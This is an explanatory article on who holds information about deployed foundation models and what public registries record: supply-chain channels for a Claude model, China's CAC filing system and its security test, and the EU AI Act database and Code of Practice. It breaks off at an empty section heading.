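# Public registries and transparency indices for deployed foundation models

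## Who holds the facts about a deployed model, and how can they reach the public?

Public registries and transparency indices give outsiders information about the AI models that companies have put into use. A registry is an official record, kept by or for a government, to which companies or agencies must submit specified information. A transparency index is a scorecard, usually produced by researchers, that rates developers on what they disclose. Both cover foundation models, which are large AI models that companies train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks, such as answering customers or writing software. European Union law calls them general-purpose AI models. A model counts as deployed once people outside the developer's staff can use it, whether as a product, through a programming interface (a connection that lets other software send it requests), or as trained parameters, called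 weights, that anyone can download.

The facts that would fill such records are at first held privately, usually by several parties. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes a supply chain with four positions. The developer trains the model, the host runs it on its computers and answers requests, the application developer builds a product on top, and the user types into that product. One company can hold several positions: OpenAI is developer, host and application developer for ChatGPT. Different companies can also hold them. Microsoft hosted a model developed by the French company Mistral, and the language-learning company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. An application developer receives its users' data. The host receives and processes the same data, though users and application developers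 often expect privacy from the host.

### One model through three channels

Who holds the facts about a deployed model, and how they can reach the public, depends heavily on the distribution channel, the route by which the model reaches its users. For example, Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2026, is a closed model, so nobody can download its weights.

Anthropic is the developer, host and application developer for its own app. It runs the accounts, so it can count the users, and it stores their conversations. Anthropic says that its employees cannot open a consumer's chats by default, except when the user agrees to share them as feedback or designated safety staff need to review them to enforce the usage policy. Anthropic also knows which model produced each answer, and the user generally can too. When safeguards on the sibling models Opus 5 and Opus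 5.5 block a request, the app re-runs it on a less capable model, and Anthropic says that the user then sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. To find harms, the company can look for misuse in the conversations, but it cannot see what a person does with an answer after closing the app.

The second channel is Amazon Bedrock, a cloud marketplace where Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the company copies each developer's software into accounts that only its own Bedrock team operates. The developer cannot access those accounts, so it cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts and answers. AWS can count its customers and their requests, but only the customer is likely to know how many people use the model through its account, since a single business account may serve ten employees or a million shoppers.

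According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, and its staff may review whatever the checks flag. None of the traffic goes to the developer, Anthropic. Some eligible customers are exempt until the end of December 2026. In June, customers who wanted the model had to accept a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). No earlier model on Bedrock had carried such a condition. Anthropic thus gained and lost access to the prompts within half a year through a change of terms, without any change to the model or the marketplace.

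*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a third arrangement, in public beta since November, in which business customers keep the prompts in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated checks scan that storage, but staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the contents. On Bedrock, AWS runs the checks. When the checks find something suspicious, the customer's security team can retrieve a case file that contains no prompts or responses.

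The name of the cloud service selling a model does not always show who holds which data. AWS sells Fable 5 through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates (AWS, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* explains that Anthropic also runs the model and processes the data on Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace. Microsoft holds the billing and usage records there, and may share some of them with Anthropic, along with customers' contact details, according to an answer on a Microsoft forum. A developer can therefore learn something about the size of its market from a cloud company that does not share what people type.

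Business customers who call a Claude model directly can know which version they are using, because each model identifier refers to one fixed release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. However, the identifier for a release can vary by platform. Anthropic lists one release from September 2025 as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" on its own interface, while the Bedrock name adds a prefix and a suffix, so anyone comparing two records has to match the names first. The products Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards, so a record could reasonably list them as one model or two.

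The third channel is another company's product. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, and its users may never deal with Anthropic. GitHub holds the accounts, so it can count the users, and its content filters process every prompt and answer. As of July 2026, GitHub's documentation names three hosts for the Claude models in Copilot (AWS, Anthropic and Google) but doesn't specify which one handles a given request. Anthropic has agreed with GitHub not to retain any data from generally available features, except with Fable 5, for which it keeps prompts and outputs to run its safety checks. GitHub publishes the names of the models in Copilot, so users can find out that Fable 5 is among them. Users of an application whose developer publishes no such list have to guess which models it uses.

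In this channel, legal responsibility for the data also moves to the customer. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* does not cover an app that runs on Claude, because the company behind the app controls that data. Much the same is true when an employer buys Claude accounts for its staff. Anthropic says that the employer can read and export their conversation history, and that Anthropic processes the data on the employer's behalf. As for harms, a programmer who receives faulty code will probably complain to GitHub. If the code later brings down a hospital's booking system, the hospital will know about the failure but may not know that a model wrote the code.

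Developers have even less information about a deployed model when it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters. Copilot also offers Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GitHub and Microsoft manage the infrastructure it runs on, and GitHub says that no prompts go to Moonshot. The host in that case is large, but Stein and colleagues point out that application developers and private citizens could run such models on their own hardware. The hosts would then be small and scattered, which would make it difficult to collect usage data from them at scale.

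### What there is to know after release

Stein and colleagues sort the facts about deployed models into three kinds, and each kind tends to sit with a different holder.

Integration and model usage information covers how a model reaches the market, which application developers build on it and which industries take it up. Hosts usually have this information. The three researchers think governments could ask for data such as the total volume of requests, the volume by industry and by region, and the number of minutes per month the model was unavailable. Surveys can supply a rougher version, as the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses does.

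Application usage information describes what people do with a product, and application developers usually have it. It includes the purpose of a request (for example, therapy or screening job applications), how far the product lets the model use tools such as a web browser, and chat logs that users have agreed to donate anonymously. Donated logs are biased because people who know that others will read their chats may write differently or decline to take part.

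Incident and impact information covers harms, near misses and wider effects on society. Companies hold some of it, such as counts of refused requests and closed accounts. Much of the rest comes from outside the companies, through reports from people affected, surveys, and employment and income figures. A company that must publish how much misuse it finds has a reason to find less, and the published details may help attackers.

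"Interconnected" in the paper's title refers to joining these kinds of information. For example, forty reports of harm from a product imply a much higher rate of reported harm if a thousand people use it than if fifty million do, so interpreting the reports requires usage figures. Information of the same kind also needs to be joined. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. Each request may look harmless, so only someone who can compare many of them can detect the attack. If the attacker spread the attempts over three channels, each host could be left with only a third of them.

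Tests before release cannot replace any of this. Developers and governments run them and can find real faults, but testers cannot observe the circumstances in which a model will be used. Stein and colleagues stress that risks arise from a system's interaction with people and institutions, and that adding tools to a system can extend its abilities in ways that are hard to predict. In hiring, for example, a tester can check before release whether a model ranks identical CVs differently according to the applicant's name. But whether one biased model shuts the same applicants out of a whole industry depends on how many employers adopt it, which is determined only after release.

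The case for a large government role in collecting such information is weaker than the case that the information matters. It rests mainly on analogies with other industries, where Stein and colleagues call monitoring "at least partly effective". They acknowledge that transport accident investigation sharply reduced deaths only in high-income countries. They also list drawbacks: prompts contain personal data, figures on who uses what can help competitors, and monitoring that the industry pays for can be of low quality.

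### Four ways of recording it

Besides registries and transparency indices, two other tools gather information about deployed models, but neither produces a public record by default. In private monitoring, firms that hold logs or traffic data observe models in use and keep, sell or release the results as they choose. Examples include the safety checks on Bedrock and the website traffic estimates sold by companies such as SimilarWeb. In confidential reporting, a company gives a government information that the public cannot see. Britain's Office for National Statistics, for instance, receives aggregated data from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues suggest that similar data streams could cover AI use.

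| Tool | Who supplies the facts | Who has a duty to | Who can read them | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Companies or agencies | Those the law names | The public or officials only, depending on the law | The authority in charge, if it has the power and the staff |
| Transparency index | Developers, through what they disclose | Nobody | Anyone | Researchers check that a disclosure exists; its truth is a separate matter |
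| Private monitoring | Hosts, application developers, traffic-data firms | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | The firm and its customers, unless it publishes | The firm itself |
| Confidential reporting | Companies | Those under a legal duty; others volunteer | Government officials | The officials, if they have the means |

The last column matters more than it may seem to. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) draws a warning from the experience of social media companies. Google began reporting government demands to remove content in 2010, and by 2021 some 88 technology companies had published transparency reports. Campaign groups ranked the companies, and those with high scores, including Apple, advertised them. Yet the companies largely chose what to measure and how, and they rarely gave outsiders enough access to confirm the figures, which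 may therefore be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues want AI developers to report regularly on a fixed list of 100 indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. This would stop developers from choosing what to report, but it wouldn't by itself make the reports accurate.

### What registries do in other industries

At its simplest, a registry gives a regulator or an injured person someone to hold responsible. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries for AI models and starts from the ordinary registration of companies. A company must name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, and without that name a lawsuit would be hard to start.

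The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps several linked records on medical devices. In the first, companies register their premises and list the devices they handle and what they do with them. A second database records each device's unique identifier, product name, model and version, so that the agency can track it throughout its life. A third, called MAUDE, collects reports of harm from manufacturers, health professionals and consumers, describing the event, the product and the outcome for the patient. When a pump fails in a hospital, these records can identify its maker, its exact version and any similar failures elsewhere. They correspond roughly to records of a model's integration, version and incidents, except that the FDA has a legal right to the information and a common identifier to link it.

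Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals register, anyone who makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply its identity, its uses and data on its safety and toxicity. The agency and the member states then evaluate this information. Substances of high concern need authorisation, and the EU can restrict a dangerous substance across its territory, which can take it off the market.

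Registries differ in how thoroughly anyone checks their entries. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins must state which ones they hold, who has access and how they keep them secure. McKernon and colleagues report that inspectors then verify these disclosures and that key staff undergo background checks.

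## What does China's registry of generative AI services record?

Before a company offers a chatbot or an image generator to the public in mainland China, it generally has to file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates online content. According to the agency's *Notice on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026), 1,245 services had completed this national filing by 31 October 2026, and another 955 applications built on filed models had completed a lighter local registration. The public lists include the names of the services and the companies behind them, but not the test questions, lists of blocked keywords or descriptions of training data that companies also submit.

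### Three overlapping records

The oldest record is the algorithm registry, which the CAC opened in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses the next video or headline a user sees. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, studied the registry's online instruction manual because its full details were not public. A company reports its name, the form and field of its service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. The company has ten working days after launch to file, so the service may already be running when it does.

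In January 2023 new rules extended the registry to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people. Both the company that offers such a service and the company that supplies the technology must register, according to *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). The Chinese search company Baidu has filed its ERNIE model in both roles, once for the consumer app and website and once for products it sells to businesses. This example comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024.

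The national filing stems from the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. The text of the measures mostly repeats earlier duties to assess security and file the algorithm, but Bit Wise found that officials built a second, much stricter procedure alongside the old one. Entering the algorithm registry is largely a formality, while the national filing can involve several rounds in which officials test the model and the company retrains it.

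Local registration is for applications that call an already filed model, usually through a programming interface. The CAC's local offices handle it, and it requires somewhat less than the national filing.

All three duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". These terms are vague. Lawyers told Bit Wise that they cover all the usual public chatbots and image generators, and some people in the industry said officials had also applied them to products meant only for businesses. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a bank that builds an assistant for its own staff doesn't have to file it.

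### From the provincial office to the public list

Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau describes the filing process in its *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration*. The company gets a form from the CAC's provincial office, assesses its own service, and submits documents and test accounts. The provincial office reads the documents and tests the model. If it finds a problem, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and tries again. Once the provincial office is satisfied, it sends the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. The CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to the public list only after these steps are complete.

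The file describes the service's functions, how the algorithm works, the training data and the arrangements for moderating content. Companies attach a safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The Guangzhou bureau also asks for two kinds of test account, one with the company's content filters switched on and one with them off. Officials can use both to check whether the model itself avoids forbidden content or a filter catches it afterwards. Companies that only need local registration can leave out the safety assessment report.

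Little of this reaches the public. The first national list, released in April 2024, gave each model's name, the filing company, its territory and a registration number, according to DataGuidance's *China: CAC announces the release of registered information* (2024). The algorithm registry gives more detail. Trivium China, a research firm that copied the records into a spreadsheet, reports in *Seeking the next DeepSeek* that they include approval dates, very brief descriptions, a label for business or consumer use and, for consumer services, the app or website that contains the algorithm. Companies in that registry also publish a short account of the algorithm's principles, operation, uses and purpose.

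| Record | Who files | Check before approval | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | Providers of recommendation or content-generating services, and their technology suppliers | Mostly paperwork | Name, owner, number, short description, app or website, account of how the algorithm works |
| National filing | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Document reviews and model tests, provincial then national | Model name, filing company, territory, number |
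| Local registration | Providers of applications that call a filed model | Local review, with no safety assessment report | The application and its launch number |

For example, the education company TAL filed a model that teaches mathematics, which is listed under the number Beijing-MathGPT-20231016. The number gives the place of filing, the model's name and a date, 16 October 2023, which together make up most of what the list records. A parent can use the entry to confirm that the service went through the procedure and to see which company is responsible for it. The entry has no information on the model's size, training data, current version, number of pupils using it or safety test results.

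Another model, PengCheng Mind, has two entries. The state-backed Pengcheng National Laboratory filed it as Guangdong-pengchengmind-20240124 in the list of generative AI services, and it also has a 21-digit number in the algorithm registry. Adding the two lists together would count such models twice.

More recent entries cover software that runs on the device itself. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven such services on phones, including Apple Intelligence (Zhang Gang, 2026, *Seven On-Device Generative AI Services for Phones Complete Filing*). Apple's reported partners for the Chinese version are Alibaba and Baidu (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). None of the four fields in the original list would have recorded these partners.

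Applications that are already running must show which filed model they use and its filing number, either in a prominent place or on the product page. This lets outsiders trace a product to its underlying model. They often cannot do so elsewhere, though some companies disclose the information by choice, as GitHub does for Copilot.

### The security test behind a filing

The test has been a national standard since 1 November 2025, published as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among its drafters. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

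| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
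| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, danger to physical or mental health | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, answers that cannot help the user | 20 |

The whole bank must hold at least 2,000 questions and cover every language and type of output that the service supports. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company can decide how to distribute the rest. It must revise the bank at least once a month.

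Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the model's answers by hand. They also use keyword lists and classifiers to judge the answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions. In both rounds, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard applies this rate to the model's output before any filtering. A model can therefore give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 deliberately difficult questions and still pass, with filters left to catch such answers in the finished service.

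A separate test measures refusals, using two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as on gender and health. In a random sample of at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Without the 5 percent limit, a company could pass by making its model refuse any question about politics.

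The standard also bars companies from training on a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy" information. It requires them to keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it weekly. None of its categories deals specifically with help in making weapons or with loss of control over a model.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much a pass proves. The company writes the questions and submits its own assessment, so it could choose easy ones. The officials' tests guard against that, but the CAC doesn't publish their contents. Everyone in the industry whom Bit Wise interviewed expected these tests to focus on forbidden content, and some lawyers said the CAC had hired outside agencies to run them. The American editors of the standard's English translation say it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements on companies that compete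 so fiercely and update their models so fast.

### What the official counts measure

| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of March 2025 | 346 | not given |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC now announces its totals every two months. MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) give the two year-end figures. TechNode's *China approves 346 generative AI services under national registration scheme* (2025) gives the March figure. *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by 30 June* (2026), from the business newspaper Yicai, gives the June 2026 figures. The August and October figures follow from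 the CAC's latest notice.

Applications are growing faster than models. Companies completed 446 national filings and 330 local registrations in 2025. In the first ten months of 2026 they completed 497 filings and 520 registrations, with 224 of those registrations in September and October. Trivium predicted in April 2025 that new foundation models would slow down while applications built on the winners multiplied. Applications have multiplied, but filings show no sign of slowing. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 48 filings in January and February 2026, and there were 133 in September and October.

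Local government payments account for some of the growth, though nobody knows how much. *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian's study for ChinaTalk of more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, reports that dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Xuhui District in Shanghai raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. These rewards give a company with a modest product a reason to file it early, and perhaps to choose where to file it. Local governments then cite the totals as evidence of innovation. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), Beijing's municipal government advertised more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total.

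### What analysts have learned, and what the lists miss

Each entry is thin, but thousands of them together show what kinds of organisations register and where they are based. By April 2025 Trivium had collected 3,739 records, 3,234 from the algorithm registry and 505 for generative AI services. About 22 percent belonged to organisations with ties to the state. Only 19 records, or 0.5 percent, belonged to foreign multinationals, and most of those were tools supporting an existing business, such as IKEA's shopping assistant. Nearly 80 percent came from five places: Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu. Trivium treats its results as preliminary. It identified state ties through bulk database searches and used a DeepSeek model to sort the records by industry, then checked a sample of 500.

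Qian also found that entries for new deployments of existing models rose about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and entries for newly developed models rose about six months after. This fits the time that Qian says official review usually takes, which is two to three months for a deployment and two to five for a new model. The records also identify public bodies that offer AI services to citizens. Public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had deployed seven customer service assistants. Because filing is a legal duty, the registry includes companies regardless of their attitude to disclosure. Alibaba had 66 entries in Trivium's data and DeepSeek had 3, though both score low on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

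Those two numbers also show that a count of entries reveals little about a developer. Alibaba has so many entries because it owns many apps. A chatbot with a hundred million users gets one entry, the same as a helper in a fast-food app, and the lists contain no usage figures to distinguish them. They also don't record which model a filed model is based on. In Trivium's data, 971 records contain the Chinese term for "large model". Trivium suspects that most of these describe lightly adapted copies of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, but its data had no field it could use to check.

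The registry does not show new model versions, which is its most serious gap for anyone tracking deployed models. It lists DeepSeek R1, V3.1 and V3.2 all as "DeepSeek", so a researcher cannot learn from it that DeepSeek has replaced the model inside its chatbot. Under the national standard, an important update calls only for a new in-house assessment. The CAC counted only one change to a filed service in September and October 2026. A new type of device, however, can lead to a public change. *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (AppleInsider, 2026) reports that Apple added the iPad and Mac to its entry.

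Qian estimates that the dates in the registry are typically about three months later than the actual development or deployment. Some uses never appear because the law does not cover them. These are tools used inside companies, military systems, and services offered only abroad, including Chinese open-weight models that people in other countries download and run.

### A public record and a means of control

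The CAC built the registration procedure to supervise what AI services tell the public, and the public list is a by-product. This helps to explain what the list contains. An official following up on an offending answer needs a company name and a number, and already has the keyword list and test accounts on file. A researcher comparing models would need the test results, which the list doesn't include. Trivium presents the registry as a valuable resource for researchers, a "comprehensive open list" with no counterpart in the United States, which is fair for the names of products and companies.

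Scholars disagree about how strong a control registration is. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many firms merely register their security assessments with local offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, argues that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise, who sets out both views, concludes that regulators get access to models before launch and can keep them offline. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan on the national filing, since a model gets no number until two levels of government have approved it. Zhang's description fits the algorithm registry better.

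The CAC publishes only successful filings, and a company that falls short can adjust its model and resubmit it indefinitely, so nobody outside the agency can calculate a failure rate. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36kr counted 305 models in the country, about 45 percent of which had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to release them.

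Enforcement against unfiled services began before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT and told their developers that they lacked the permits China required (Xie and Zhao 2023, *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services*). A company that controls a distribution channel can enforce the rules for the state much faster than officials could by pursuing each developer separately.

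More recently, the CAC has run its own campaign against abuses in AI applications. In the first phase, in 2026, it dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026). The product total covers rule-breaking in general, so it is not a count of unfiled services. But it is more than six times the number of filed services and registered applications on the official lists at the end of October, which was about 2,200.

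## What does European Union law put on public record?

The European Union has no public register of foundation models. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to enter them in an EU database, most of which will be public. Developers of foundation models have separate duties. They must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the content they trained it on. If the model is powerful enough to be presumed to pose "systemic risk" under the Act, they must also notify the European Commission, which must publish a list of such models.

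The two regimes exist because the Act distinguishes models from systems. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. OpenAI therefore doesn't enter its GPT models in the database, but a company that sells a recruitment product running on one may have to enter that product.

### What the database will hold

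Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Article 49 requires the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, to register the system before doing so. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. A private user, such as a supermarket chain that buys a hiring tool, does not have to.

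Annex VIII sets the fields, and Article 71 makes the entries public and machine-readable, apart from a restricted section.

| Who registers | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, including those of any EU representative; trade name; purpose; short description of the data, inputs and operating logic; whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled; any certificate from an outside assessor; EU countries where it is available; declaration that it meets the law; instructions for use |
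| Provider that says its system is not high-risk, although it serves a listed area | Contact details; trade name; purpose; the exemption it relies on; market status |
| Public authority that uses a high-risk system | Contact details; link to the provider's entry; summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where the law requires one, on data protection |

Suppose a city's software flags a woman's benefit claim for investigation. She could look up the vendor, the software's stated purpose and a summary of the city's own assessment of how the software affects people's rights in the EU database. The database has no fields for the foundation model the software runs on, if any, the number of people affected or past failures. China, by contrast, requires an application to display the name and filing number of its model.

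Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, shows that entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are in a separate section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can read. These entries also contain less information than others. The supplier leaves out the description of the data and operating logic, the certificate and the instructions for use, and the police force leaves out its impact assessments. If the supplier claims that its system is not high-risk, the entry doesn't give the exemption the supplier relies on.

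Providers of systems for critical infrastructure register them at national level, and Article 49 does not require countries to publish those records. The Act does not cover military or national security systems. When the Commission drafted the law, it estimated that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements under it.

### When the entries are due

The database has no compulsory entries yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, days before they were to apply. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission had wanted the date to depend on its own decision that technical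 standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on fixed dates.

Only the 2027 date matters much for the database, because Article 49 covers the eight listed areas and not regulated products. The amendment postpones the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 49 is in the fifth. The duty to register has therefore formally applied since August 2026, but it has no practical effect until December 2027, when the rules that define a high-risk system begin to apply.

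Many older systems may never be registered. The Act will cover a system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private employers for years without registering it. Whether a new foundation model inside an old product counts as a significant change will probably depend on the product.

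### The dispute over self-exempted systems

Article 6(3) exempts a system in one of the eight areas from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. The provider makes this judgement itself but must still register the system under Article 49(2). That entry is the only public record of the decision.

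In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delete Article 49(2). It presented the change as "reducing the registration burden" for systems whose tasks were not high-risk. The Commission considered a public entry disproportionate because the Act treats these systems as posing little danger, and their providers would still have to document their reasoning and show it to national authorities on request.

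Civil society groups, including European Digital Rights, replied that companies could then exempt themselves without anyone knowing. The EU's data protection authorities largely agreed in a joint opinion in January 2026. They advised keeping the duty because removing it would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim exemptions they were not entitled to.

The critics had the better argument on one practical point, which is that an authority can request an assessment only if it knows the system exists. Without the database, it would often have to learn of the system from a complaint or a news story. National authorities were also not well placed to look for systems themselves. *EU AI Regulation Enters "Substantive Enforcement" Phase* (Gao Ya, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing which found that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point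 for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

Parliament and the Council kept the duty to register these systems but shortened the registration form. The European Union's amending regulation calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but it deletes two points from the relevant list in Annex VIII, the short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption (point 7) and the list of EU countries where the system is available (point 9).

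The loss of point 7 is more serious. For example, the entry for a tool that sorts job applications into folders will state that the provider relies on the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but it won't explain why sorting applicants is narrow or procedural. A regulator could ask for the full assessment, but a rejected applicant could see only the claim and would have little basis for challenging it.

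### How foundation models stayed out of the database

The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 would have required every developer to register each foundation model publicly in the same database and keep the entry up to date. The entry would have described the data sources, the model's capabilities and limitations, foreseeable risks and the measures against them, and any remaining risks, with an explanation of why they remained. It would also have listed the computing power and training time, the results of benchmarks and of internal and external tests, and the EU countries where the model was available.

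Negotiators dropped the plan at the end of that year. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and preferred codes of conduct. The compromise set light duties for all models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. Most of the information Parliament had wanted published would go to regulators instead. Only the data sources remained fully public, through the training summary.

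| Document | Regulators | Companies that build on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results | On request | No | No |
| Information on capabilities and limitations for those integrating the model | Can demand it | Yes | No |
| Copyright policy | Can demand it | No | The Code of Practice encourages a summary |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
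| Notification that a model has systemic risk | The Commission | No | Only the model's place on the list |
| Reports of serious incidents, for models with systemic risk | Yes | No | No |

Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two rows, unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this exemption does not cover the training summary. For most open-weight models, the summary is therefore the only document that EU law requires the developer to publish.

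### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Code's transparency chapter contains a standard documentation form, which includes fields for the model's size, the energy used in training and the distribution channels through which the model reaches the EU market. An official who requests a completed form would see these channels listed in one place, while outsiders can only piece them together from product pages. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information in the form but doesn't require it.

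Signatories whose models have systemic risk send two further documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises foundation models. A safety and security framework sets out how the company manages severe risks in general, and a model report applies that framework to a particular model. The company must publish summaries of both only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

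The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a framework must describe who oversees risks within the company, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides independent assurance. This description would interest outsiders after an accident because it would show who had been responsible for preventing it. The AI Office will have the description, but a published summary could leave it out.

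### The missing list of systemic-risk models

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 52 gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets this threshold or they know that it will. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can designate models as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

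Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. This is the only public record of foundation models that the Act requires the Commission itself to keep. The duty has applied since August 2025, but as of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published a list.

The Commission's priorities may be part of the explanation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reports on an internal document that put the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the tasks to postpone. But those criteria matter mainly for models below the threshold, so postponing them can't explain why models above it are absent. Confidentiality may be another reason, since developers sometimes have to notify the Commission before a launch and a complete list could reveal products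 they have not announced.

The AI Office evidently has its own working list of systemic-risk models. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of these models received extra questions when the Office sent its first formal questions in August. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, so he saw the requests first-hand.

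Even a published list might contain only names, as the Act prescribes no other fields, but that would still be an improvement. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, adds that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

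### What the training summaries reveal

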